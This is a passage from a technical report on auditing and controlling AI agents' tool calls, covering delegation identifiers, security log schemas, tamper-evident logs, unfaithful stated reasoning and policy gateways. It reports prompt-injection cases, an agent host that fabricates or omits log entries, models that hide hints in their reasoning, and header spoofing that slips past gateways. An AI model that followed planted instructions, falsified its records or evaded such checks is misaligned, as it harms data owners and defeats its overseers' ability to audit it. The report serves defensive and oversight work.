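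The paper's text and its results table also disagree. The text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but the table lists both under the time window. Swapping two column headings wouldn't fix this, because the two figures would need to move in opposite directions. The recall discrepancy matters more, because current practice misses at least a fifth of the events in the worst 5% of parallel delegations if the text is right, but none if the table is right.

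The sub-agent workflow was meant to strain the links between parent and child delegations by having sub-agents run in separate software with separate traces. In the simulation, though, each of those delegations produced a single connected trace, so the workflow didn't test the links as intended, and even the trace method has a median recall of 1 there. It is still unknown whether parent links hold up when sub-agents run on another company's platform. No neutral test exists that could settle this, since Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates a complete chain of provenance.

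### What it costs and what it saves

To measure the overhead, Mishra and Sharad ran a small deployment with real tool calls, 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events. CIM's extra fields increased the size of an event from 341 bytes to 588. A company whose agents make ten million tool calls a day would store about 2.5 gigabytes more each day before compression, which costs little. The gateway's extra processing took 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. These times exclude the network trip to a gateway on another machine, and Mishra and Sharad expect them to rise at full scale.

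CIM reduces analysts' work. Searches with it ran about as fast as searches without it but needed one to three steps instead of six to 14. A step is something like joining two logs, translating one tool's field names, or matching a person's accounts in different systems. Rebuilding one task across several systems took one or two steps with CIM and six to nine without it. Finding a sequence that looks like data theft took two or three steps with CIM and eight to 14 without it. Mishra and Sharad counted the steps in query plans they wrote themselves, and they didn't time any analysts. Some of the work moves instead of disappearing, since someone has to write the gateway's rules for translating each tool's operations and update them when the tool changes, but doing that once is better than doing it in the middle of an investigation.

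### Shared vocabularies for security logs

Companies are more likely to adopt a delegation field if it fits the log formats they already use. The most prominent is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open-source vocabulary that gives security products common names for things like users, files and logins. It has more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI systems, including the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and the role each participant played.

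None of the new fields is meant to identify a delegation. According to the reference pages of Tenzir, which makes software for handling security data, the AI fields include an identifier for a session or conversation. OCSF also has an older optional field, "correlation_uid", that links events from the same activity, transaction or security incident. It could hold a delegation identifier, but it could also hold many other things, because Tenzir's guidance is to fill it whenever events have "some grouping characteristic, or similarity of any form". The guidance gives the example of a single scan for security flaws.

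The guidance also allows another program to fill in the field after collection. One event might therefore hold an identifier that a gateway attached as the agent acted, while another holds an identifier guessed by a program that grouped events by time, and the two would look alike. OCSF permits extensions, so a company can define a separate delegation field that only its gateway may fill.

OCSF and CIM also use different verbs. OCSF's general class for API calls (requests from one program to another) has four main activities, which Query's *API Activity* lists as create, read, update and delete. These describe what happens to a record, whereas CIM's verbs also show who gains access to it. In the OCSF class, posting pay figures in a company channel and saving them in a private note would both most naturally count as "create". In CIM the post is a "share" and the note is a "write", and an investigator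 needs that distinction here. OCSF has more specific classes for activities such as email and file hosting, but *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, builds its agent events on the general class. Its basic example labels the activity "Agent Tool Use" and gives it the number 1, which means "create" in OCSF, so software that relies on the number would classify an agent's reads as creations.

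Microsoft has its own format for agent events in Sentinel, its product for collecting and searching security logs. The format has columns for the user, the session, the request, the agent that acted and the agent it addressed, so an analyst can see one agent handing work to another. It has no column for a delegation or a trace, although a company could put either in the column for additional fields. In its documentation for version 0.1.0, Microsoft says it hasn't set a fixed list of event types because agents can do so many different things. That is understandable in a young format, but it means two products can log the same action under different names.

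CIM doesn't have to compete with these formats, since Mishra and Sharad say that OCSF or OpenTelemetry could carry its fields. Standardising the identifier field's name is relatively easy, but the companies that use it also have to agree on who may create an identifier, when a new one begins and what a missing one means. According to AWS, OCSF's maintainers have started working with OpenTelemetry's to bring security logs and traces closer together. That collaboration would be a natural place to make those decisions.

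### Recording the whole chain with each action

Some designs record the people and agents involved instead of a delegation identifier. A sample audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the calling task's span to represent the chain of delegation. This is simple, and correct as long as each task gets its authority from the task that called it. It is misleading when the sales assistant asks the finance agent for a figure, because it would look as if the authority to open the ledger came from Ortiz.

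*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, stores more with each action. It records the full list of participants, starting with the person who made the request. For a chart in the sales summary, the list would be Ortiz, the sales assistant and the charting sub-agent. *SARC* also records which agent chose the action, which agent carried it out, the tool, the rules that software checked, and the authority that remained after combining everyone's limits. An investigator can read all of this from one event without following links to parent delegations, whose records may be missing.

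But the list of participants is the same for every job that Ortiz gives the sales assistant. The SARC records for the sales summary and the cost review would differ only if the tasks came with different authority or different rules. If Ortiz's account supplies the same permissions for both, the record of the pay table could again belong to either task. A delegation identifier would distinguish the two tasks, and an event can hold both the identifier and the list of participants.

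*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the complete chain of responsibility. This measure would suit a comparison of these designs. It could count every action the agents took, including those a gateway missed, whereas recall within the gateway's own records covers only the actions it recorded. A fair test would also need to count the actions that a method assigns to the wrong delegation.

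Neither an identifier nor a list of participants explains why an agent did something. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, CIM would have correctly placed the leak under the user's request to look at open issues, but it would not have shown that a stranger's text had prompted the leak. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph meant to capture this by connecting what an agent read to its goals, reasoning and actions. The researchers used it to reconstruct four attacks they had designed themselves, including one in which malicious text stayed in an agent's memory between sessions. These tests show that the method can work, but not how often it would. The method also requires a company to keep much more of what the model read and wrote. In the sales case, the log could contain a second copy of the pay figures, and more people may be able to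 open the log than the pay table itself.

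## Keeping records that an auditor can rely on

Engineers keep most agent logs to find faults, and a log with a few gaps is usually good enough for that. If an entry is missing, they can run the task again. Rerunning the task rarely helps an auditor, since the agent may take different steps the second time. Audits also often begin with a dispute, so the auditor can't assume that whoever kept the log was honest.

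### From debugging log to evidence

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a log that would be useful to engineers. The software wraps an agent's functions while it runs, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. It records the agent's function calls, its exchanges with the model (including any reasoning the model writes out), and its requests to databases and other outside systems. Each record has a timestamp and trace identifiers, so an engineer can see which model text came before a database query. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements, including of the low overhead it claims.

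Two of its design choices suit debugging better than auditing. First, the agent keeps running if logging fails. That is sensible when stopping would delay a customer's order, but it means an agent could open the pay table without leaving a record. For restricted data, a company may prefer a gateway that blocks any call it cannot log. Second, the design doesn't protect records from later changes, so whoever controls the agent's program can rewrite them.

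A log used as evidence has to meet a higher standard. It should be complete, with an entry for every action that matters, and it should have integrity, meaning that nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. Each entry must identify the agent and person behind the action, as well as the program that wrote the entry. The company also has to keep the log long enough to investigate incidents it discovers late. Context.ai took about two months to learn that its intruder had probably taken tokens, so a 30-day limit could have erased the earliest records of the intrusion. Some laws also set a minimum retention period. The company has to control who can open the log too, because a record of everything its agents read is itself worth stealing.

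### What one entry should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each event eight fields. The table fills them in with invented values for one event, the reading of the pay table, and adds the model's stated reason as a ninth row.

| Field | Entry for the pay table | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | read_table, staff_pay | The host, which received the model's text |
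| Rule check | Access rule, version 12: allowed | The gateway |
| Human approval | None required | The authorisation server |
| Call that ran | read_table, staff_pay, 08:00:23 UTC | The gateway and the pay system |
| Effect | 412 rows returned; fingerprint of the result | The pay system |
| Material already read | Fingerprints of the sales spreadsheet and the customer search | The host |
| Software | Versions of the model, host and tool | The host; the auditor can compare them with the inventory |
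| Authority | Delegation "q4-summary", from Ortiz to the sales assistant | The gateway |
| Stated reason | "Staff costs may explain the change in margin" | Nobody; the model wrote it |

The last column matters as much as the others. The pay system and the gateway recorded events they observed themselves, and neither is part of the agent. The host is part of the agent, so its entries carry less weight. The proposed call and the call that ran are usually identical. If they differ, something changed the request after the model produced it.

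Records of approvals need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The company's policy requires approvals to be stored on the authorisation server, but the server has none that covers the email. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but this shows only that the chat window registered a click under somebody's account. Better evidence would be an approval stored by the server that includes the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

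A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* proves this for rules that software can apply. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. The rule that pay data may go only to the personnel department depends on who could read the chat channel at the time. Without the membership list, an auditor could have the full text of the message and still not know whether anyone broke the rule. Companies should therefore write their rules first and use them to decide which fields to log.

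Separate fields also make searches more exact. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the rule check that applied to it. A text search returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, while a search on the rule field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the failure and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Making later changes visible

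A hash is a fingerprint of the kind an inventory can hold for a tool list. The most common type, SHA-256, is 32 bytes long whatever the length of the text. A hash chain uses it to tie each log entry to the ones before:

1. The gateway writes entry 1 and computes its hash.
2. It puts that hash inside entry 2 and then hashes entry 2, so the new hash depends on both entries.
3. It carries on in the same way, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

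If someone deletes the entry for the pay table, the next entry contains a hash that matches nothing before it.

A hash chain alone protects only against a careless intruder, because someone who controls the log can change an entry and then recompute every later hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds to write a chained entry. At that speed, rebuilding a million entries would take under a minute.

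The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as an audit firm or storage that doesn't allow overwriting. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, supplies its latest hash on request for this purpose. The outside copy reveals nothing about the entries, but a rewritten log will no longer match it. An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last copy without detection, so a company that sends a copy every hour leaves up to an hour of the log exposed.

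To check one old entry against a chain's latest hash, an auditor has to work through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The program hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
          root
        /      \
      AB        CD
     /  \      /  \
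    A    B    C    D
```

Suppose the auditor wants proof that entry C is in the log. The company supplies C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The auditor hashes C, combines that with D's hash to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with a root that an outsider already holds. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, which helps when neighbouring entries concern other people.

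A digital signature adds proof of who wrote an entry. The gateway signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This doesn't help if an intruder has stolen the private key or the gateway's owner wants to falsify the record, because either could sign false entries. *Auditable Agents* grades protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale has no level for copies of the log held outside the company, which matter more than signatures when the company is a party to the dispute.

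Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a log of 10,000 artificial events, changing it at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Merkle roots for each batch of 100 events caught those changes too. Only outside copies revealed a fork, in which a log's owner shows different people different histories that are each consistent. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they show that the software works but don't show that it would survive a real attack. The nine-out-of-ten rate also applies only if the intruder leaves the later hashes unchanged.

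Their full system uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. It publishes its outside copies on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or about $92 a day for four million daily events. Batches of 1,000 would reduce that to about $9. Most companies don't need this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and recommend a blockchain when organisations in dispute never agreed on a third party to trust.

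The delay is small too. *Auditable Agents* reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each call and writes a signed, chained record, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods reveals an event that nobody recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's log and making the agent's host write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the host left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were false from the start and nobody changed them afterwards.

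Zhao proves that no method that reads only an agent's log can rule out an unapproved action missing from it. Suppose an agent sends three emails with approval and logs all three. If it also sends a fourth without approval and doesn't log it, the log is the same and every signature still verifies. The proof also shows that it is easier to establish that a company broke its approval rule than that it always followed it. One reliable record of an unapproved email, together with a complete list of approvals, is enough to show a violation. To show that the company always followed the rule, an auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any email missing from the log.

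Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, lost information even without tampering. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked calls that the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor may want to know what a model tried to do.

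Their solution is a second record from a program that the host doesn't control. This program logs everything that passes between host and model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the two records in both directions to find entries that are missing from the host's record or were invented. The researchers finalized the comparison rules for one set of runs before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented or altered text raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. On an earlier set, the rules had flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. The researchers then added exemptions for harmless text, which cut the number to one.

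The tests used coding tasks of no more than seven minutes, and the comparison does not work if an agent can avoid the second recorder. Even so, they show that a record of processes is more useful as the second record than a record of model traffic. In 14 further runs, a program altered the results of software tests before either the model or the host's log received them. The record of model traffic contained the same false results, because those were what the model had received. The record of processes revealed the alteration in all 11 runs where there was a failing test to hide. For the sales assistant, the equivalent check is to compare the agent's log with the pay system's own log, since a second copy of what the model received could contain the same error.

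### Connecting events in a graph

A list in order of time makes neighbouring events look related. A provenance graph instead records how they are related. Its nodes are pieces of content, such as the pay table, and events, such as a tool call, and its links state what one had to do with the other. Part of the graph for the sales summary would look like this:

```
sales spreadsheet ──┐
customer segments ──┼──> model call ──> channel message
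pay table ──────────┘
```

An investigator can trace the links back from the message to everything that may have influenced it, or forward from the pay table to everywhere its figures may have gone.

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine kinds of link, which need different kinds of proof. Software can log that the model call used the pay table. To establish that the message derives from the table, someone has to compare their contents. To establish that it depended on the table, someone has to rerun the task without the table and see whether the message changes. The survey therefore recommends marking each link as recorded by software, inferred afterwards, or declared by the agent, so that an auditor can tell guesses from log entries.

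Wang and colleagues also describe four possible measures for scoring such records, including the share of real events that a trace contains, but conclude that none has an agreed definition. They found little reported protection against tampering in the systems they reviewed. About a quarter of the 71 works in the survey had not been peer reviewed. Because these works are concentrated in observability and enforcement, Wang and colleagues advise extra caution about the survey's findings on those topics.

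Li and colleagues reconstructed their four attacks using a graph called Agent-BOM. Seven types of node represent lasting parts of the system, such as tools and long-term memory, and seven represent stages of a run, such as goals, decisions and actions. An audit finds a suspicious node, traces its origins and then its effects, and checks whether the whole path meets the conditions for a particular kind of attack.

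Their memory attack shows why this can be worth the effort. An attacker disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in memory as if it were a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its workspace. A log sorted by session would record the odd note and the deletion separately, leaving the deletion unexplained, whereas the graph connects them through the stored memory.

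Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, however, and assume that nobody can tamper with the data-collection software. Several of their node types represent the model's reasoning and decisions. When these come from text the model wrote about itself, the links belong in the "declared" category.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but they can write plausible reasons that had little to do with what they did. If an auditor finds "staff costs may explain the change in margin" in the log, that may or may not be why the agent opened the pay table. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model sometimes made up a chain of reasoning to fit an answer it had been given. The text looked normal, and researchers could tell that the reasoning was made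 up only by tracing the model's internal computation.

Models also leave influences out of their stated reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a planted instruction influenced an agent, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. If agents mention such an instruction 20% of the time when it influences them and never when it doesn't, the lack of a mention lowers the probability only to 44%. The experiments used hints in test questions, so the rate for an agent at work could be quite different.

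The reliability of stated reasoning also varies. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that models rely on their written reasoning more when a problem needs heavy computation and when developers have trained them specifically to reason. Reading a table and posting a summary is a simple task, so the sales assistant's stated reasoning may be less reliable.

Researchers have tests for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement did not affect it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that the reasoning should contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Reasoning fails this test if it leaves out a hint that affected the answer.

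It is often simpler for an investigator to change the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal state predicted the results of such changes better than the transcript alone did.

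An investigator could use the same method on the GitHub attack by running the agent 30 times with the planted text in the issue and 30 times without it. This requires the full text the model received, the same version of the model, and simulated tools so that no run publishes anything. The result shows what tends to cause the behaviour, which is strong evidence about the original run but not proof.

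Designers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. AgentTrace logs it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private material, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning still seems worth keeping for a short time where the contract allows, labelled as the model's own account, because a line such as "the issue asks me to publish this" can give an investigator a good lead.

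### How much content to store

Metadata, the facts about a call without its contents, takes little storage. Mishra and Sharad measured 588 bytes per event. At that size, four million events a day take about 2.4 gigabytes, and a year of them would fit on one ordinary disk. A billion events a day take 588 gigabytes, or about 215 terabytes a year, which needs a budget but one that a company that large can afford.

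The contents of calls take far more space. If we assume that arguments and results average 20 kilobytes a call, four million calls a day produce 80 gigabytes. Prompts add to this because each call to the model includes everything the agent has read so far. If every step of a 100-step task adds 20 kilobytes, the new text comes to 2 megabytes, but storing every prompt in full takes 101 megabytes. Software can avoid this duplication by storing each text once and referring to it by its hash. Tsvetkov's *MCP governance for an AI coding agent without breaking the audit chain* describes Akmon, a coding agent that keeps hashes of each tool call's input and output in its log and the contents in separate files.

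Privacy is usually the harder problem, because a log that captures everything puts pay figures, medical details, passwords and access tokens in one place. But a log with only metadata would often be useless for finding an instruction planted in something the agent read.

A company can store metadata for every call but the contents of only some. If the file store keeps old versions of the sales spreadsheet, a hash is enough to identify the one the agent read, and a second copy adds only risk. The log should keep its own copy of text from strangers, such as a web page or an issue, because an attacker can edit it after the attack. It should also keep the messages an agent sends out, unless the receiving system reliably keeps them.

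Hashes can leak information too. If a tool returns a single salary, in whole pounds between 20,000 and 200,000, there are only about 180,000 possible results. A computer can hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it prevents this.

Encryption can limit who reads the contents a company keeps. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything in it.

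Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* computes its hashes over fingerprints of the contents and the decisions made. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rows, and the chain still verifies. A remaining row might still show that Ortiz's agent opened the pay table on 4 January, which is information about Ortiz. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who propose a similar method, caution that whether it satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances.

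### How an auditor works through a case

The claim "Our sales assistant protects pay data" is too vague to audit. Zhao wants the auditor and the company to agree on four things before anyone looks at a record: the rule and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how the evidence will determine whether the claim is true. A checkable version might be that, in January, once the sales assistant had opened the pay table, it never posted later in the same run to a channel with any member who lacked access to that table. This is stricter than the original claim because it forbids even posts that contain no pay figures, but an auditor can check it without interpreting the messages.

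The auditor then compares the logs before choosing any cases. If the pay system recorded 43 reads by the sales assistant and the gateway recorded only 40, the auditor first needs to find out why, because a sample drawn from the gateway's log could not include the three extra reads. The auditor also checks the log's hashes against the outside copies.

Zhao's method doesn't cover sampling, but a large company can't examine every run by hand. Suppose the assistant made 3,000 runs in January and opened the pay table in 40 of them. The auditor should examine all 40, plus a random sample of the other 2,960 in case pay data reached the assistant some other way, such as through a spreadsheet someone had pasted it into. If 300 random runs are all clean, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 2,960 have a problem. But a sample of that size can easily miss rare problems. If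 three of the 2,960 runs leaked pay data, the sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of them.

For each selected run, the auditor gathers every event with the same delegation and trace identifiers and puts them in order. Mishra and Sharad call everything a delegation touched, across all systems, its "blast radius". The auditor checks each call against the tool's own log, looks up who was in the channel when the message went out, and asks for the key to the contents only if questions remain after checking the metadata.

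The results from Dai and colleagues suggest caution for a company that wants an AI model to do this reading. Three models read agents' records and correctly named the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. The model that best separated altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people did no better, noticing 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspecting 10% of the clean ones. Software is better suited to comparing a record with an independent one, and readers are more useful for working out what the confirmed events mean.

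Zhao allows three verdicts: the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. If a company lost an hour of approval logs while moving to new storage, the lack of a recorded approval from that hour doesn't show that nobody gave one. The auditor should report that case as undecidable, name the record that would have settled it, and list the lost log as a separate failure.

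## Checking tool calls before they run

An audit in February can show that pay figures reached the chat channel in January, but by then anyone in the channel may have read them. Software can block such a message before it is sent, but the check has to be quick and can't take into account what the agent will do next. Each wrong refusal also interrupts somebody's work.

### One call through a gateway

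Suppose the sales assistant has already read the sales spreadsheet, the customer segments and the pay table, and the model now produces a call to post its summary. A gateway could handle that call as follows:

1. **Intercept.** The call goes to the gateway instead of the chat system and waits there.
2. **Gather.** The gateway collects the facts that its rules depend on.
3. **Evaluate.** It tests the rules for this tool against those facts.
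4. **Decide.** It allows the call, refuses it, alters it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. **Record.** It logs the facts, the version of the rules and the decision.

For this call, the facts might be:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ortiz | The access token |
| Agent | sales-assistant | The access token |
| Tool | post_message | The call |
| Arguments | The channel and the text of the message | The call |
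| Data labels | Who may read each source, and who is in the channel | The tools that hold the data |
| History | The agent has read the spreadsheet, the segments and the pay table | The gateway's record of earlier calls in this delegation |

*ActGov* (2026) describes a checkpoint that combines similar inputs. It allows a call only if the current task's permissions cover it and it breaks none of the other rules. A language model fills in some of the facts, such as where an argument came from, but ordinary software makes the decision. This prevents a planted instruction from overriding the rules, though the decision can still be wrong if the model gets a fact wrong.

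Rules can conflict, so the gateway needs an order for applying them. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the rules that forbid a call come first. If none of those matches, the software looks for a rule that allows the call, and if it finds none, it blocks the call. A new tool is therefore unusable until someone writes a rule for it, which is a nuisance but safer than the reverse. In a simplified form of that notation, the sales assistant's rules could be:

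```
forbid post_message      if the channel has members from outside the company
allow  read_file         if Ortiz may open the file
allow  search_customers  if Ortiz may search customer records
allow  read_table        if Ortiz may open the table
allow  post_message      if Ortiz may post in the channel
```

Progent's own conditions cover only the tool's name and arguments, so a company would have to add lookups for Ortiz's permissions and the channel's members.

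Companies can also stack policies, with general rules above the rules for a particular task. In Progent, the task's rules apply only where the general rules have not already allowed or forbidden the call. So if the company's general rules allow all reading, a stricter rule for the sales summary cannot stop the agent from reading the pay table. The general rules should therefore allow only calls that are harmless in every task.

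When Progent refuses a tool call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the agent in place of a result. By default, it returns a message with the reason and an invitation to try other tools or arguments. This lets a harmless task continue, but an agent that cannot post its summary in the chat channel may try to email it instead. So a rule about pay data should cover every tool that can send data.

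Altering a call carries a hidden risk if the result doesn't describe the change. A gateway could redirect the summary to a smaller channel or remove a column of figures, and the model would carry on as if its original call had gone through. It might then tell Ortiz that everyone has the summary.

### What MCP's headers let a gateway decide

A gateway can read every message in full, but parsing each one takes computing time. Since July 2026, MCP calls sent over the web must repeat their most basic details in headers. For the pay table, the two main ones would be:

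```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_table
```

A gateway can use these lines to tell a tool call from a request for the list of tools. It can also refuse calls to a particular tool or limit how often agents use it. It can't tell from them whether a call is for the pay table or a sales table, because the table's name is an argument, and arguments are in the message.

Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, the proposal that introduced these headers, includes a partial remedy. A server's developer can mark an argument to be copied into its own header, such as "Mcp-Param-Table: staff_pay". Developers shouldn't mark passwords or personal data, because other equipment on the network can read and log headers. A client that has never fetched the tool's description may leave the header out, so when it is missing, a gateway should treat the table as unknown rather than assume it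 is harmless.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) release announcement says that gateways can "authorize on headers directly", but the proposal forbids treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. If a malicious client writes "read_file" in the header and "read_table" in the message, a gateway that reads only headers lets the call through, and the server must notice the mismatch and reject the call. Servers for older versions of MCP may not compare the two, so the proposal advises gateways that rely on headers to refuse those versions. Headers are enough for rejecting calls that the company never allows, but before granting access to anything sensitive, the gateway should read the message or the tool should make its own check.

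The headers also leave out most of the inputs in the table above. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, a gateway vendor's post, notes that they don't identify the caller, determine whether the call is allowed, or leave a record of it. The gateway has to get the caller's identity from the access token, and data labels and history from its own records and the tools. Many local MCP servers get no headers.

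### Rules on single calls

The rules above permit all four of the sales assistant's calls. Ortiz has the necessary permissions, the channel has no outside members, and each rule checks only one call at a time.

The company could forbid the sales assistant to open the pay table. That would be best if the agent never needed the table, but Ortiz also uses the agent to review staff costs. The permission therefore has to depend on the task, and nobody will write a new policy for every request Ortiz makes.

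Progent has a language model write the policy instead. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary in Slack, so the language model proposes a wider policy. Before the new policy takes effect, a solver (a program that can prove logical statements) checks whether it permits any call that the old one did not. A change that permits new calls needs approval, while one that only removes permissions takes effect at once.

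One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. Even if the instruction leads the language model to propose the extra permission, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion, and whoever reviews it can reject it.

The same method would probably help with the sales summary, since a policy written for that request has no obvious reason to allow access to the pay table. It cannot help with the cost review, because the agent needs both the pay table and the chat tool for that task, and a rule that applies to each call separately has to allow both. The agent might need the chat tool, for example, to tell Ortiz's team that the review is finished.

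### Rules on what the agent has already read

To catch the combination, the gateway can keep track of who may see what the agent has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach to each piece of data a label that lists the people allowed to read it. When the model combines several pieces, only people who may read all of them may receive the result. If the agent has read items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and R(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, the label on everything the model then writes is:

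L = R(*x*₁) ∩ R(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*x*ₙ)

The symbol ∩ means "people in both sets". The gateway allows a message to a channel with members M only if every member is in L (M ⊆ L).

Suppose the company has 400 staff, and the channel has 250 members.

| The agent reads | Who may read it | Who is left in L | Post to the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales spreadsheet | All 400 staff | 400 | Allowed |
| The customer segments | 300 staff, including everyone in the channel | 300 | Allowed |
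| The pay table | Ortiz and five people in the personnel department | Ortiz alone | Refused |

The five people in personnel drop out of L because they have no access to customer data. The rule blocks the leak without requiring anyone to foresee this combination of tools. It also works for tools the company adds later, as long as someone labels their data correctly.

L can shrink but never grow, so the gateway blocks too much. Once the agent has read the pay table, the gateway blocks a post containing only total sales, a message saying "the meeting is now at three", and even a message sending the pay figures to the personnel department, which is allowed to see them. Costa and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of the simple approach, because a single sensitive result restricts everything that follows. Reading several ordinary documents also shrinks L. If each of ten documents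 is open to a different, randomly chosen 80% of staff, only about 11% may read all ten. Real permissions overlap much more than that, so L shrinks less, but it still shrinks.

Resetting the label at the start of each run limits the damage, and under Ortiz's January instruction the label would be reset 31 times. But if the agent saves a note containing pay figures on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, the reset label would not stop the agent from disclosing the figures. The note needs its own label, and the system that stores the note has to keep that label.

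Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. Anything the agent reads from a stranger makes its context untrusted, and the gateway then refuses calls with serious consequences. In the GitHub attack, reading the planted issue would have made the agent's context untrusted, and the gateway would have refused to let it publish anything afterwards. The gateway would also have stopped the agent from replying to an honest bug report, even if the user had wanted it to reply.

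In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of label by letting an agent send data if either the context is trusted or all the recipients may read the data. They assume that a user who sends restricted data from a trusted context means to do so. That is reasonable when the danger is an instruction planted by an outsider. But the sales case involves no outsider, and the rule lets the pay figures through if everything the agent read came from trusted colleagues. To stop accidents as well as attacks, a company needs to check in every case that all the recipients may read the data.

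Rules based on earlier calls also require the gateway to link calls that belong together. MCP's July revision lets any copy of a server handle any request without shared storage. If a company runs two copies of its gateway, a request to read the pay table may pass through one and the chat post through the other a few seconds later. Unless the copies share their records, the second has no basis for blocking the post. The delegation identifier is a natural key for those records.

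Narrow tools make the history easier to interpret. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids an agent from uploading a file that it copied from a restricted one and hasn't rewritten since. With separate tools for copying and writing, software can match each step to the rule. If the agent has one general tool that runs typed commands, each entry in the history is a line of text, and the rule can only approximate what its author intended. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable provenance as a precondition for any rule of this kind.

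That paper tests its policies by replaying recorded runs. A company can estimate over-blocking the same way, by running last month's calls through a draft rule and counting the refusals before turning the rule on. Replay can't show what an agent would have tried after being refused.

### Rules on where the data goes

The simple rule over-blocks because it treats every message the agent writes as if it may contain everything the agent has read. A data-flow rule checks whether the restricted data is in the particular message. This is hard to determine because a model can paraphrase, round or average what it reads.

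Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids the problem by keeping restricted data away from the model that chooses the calls. In the sales case it could work like this:

1. The pay system returns the table. Showing it to the model would shrink L, so the agent's software stores the table in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as "#read_table_0". It does the same with the customer segments.
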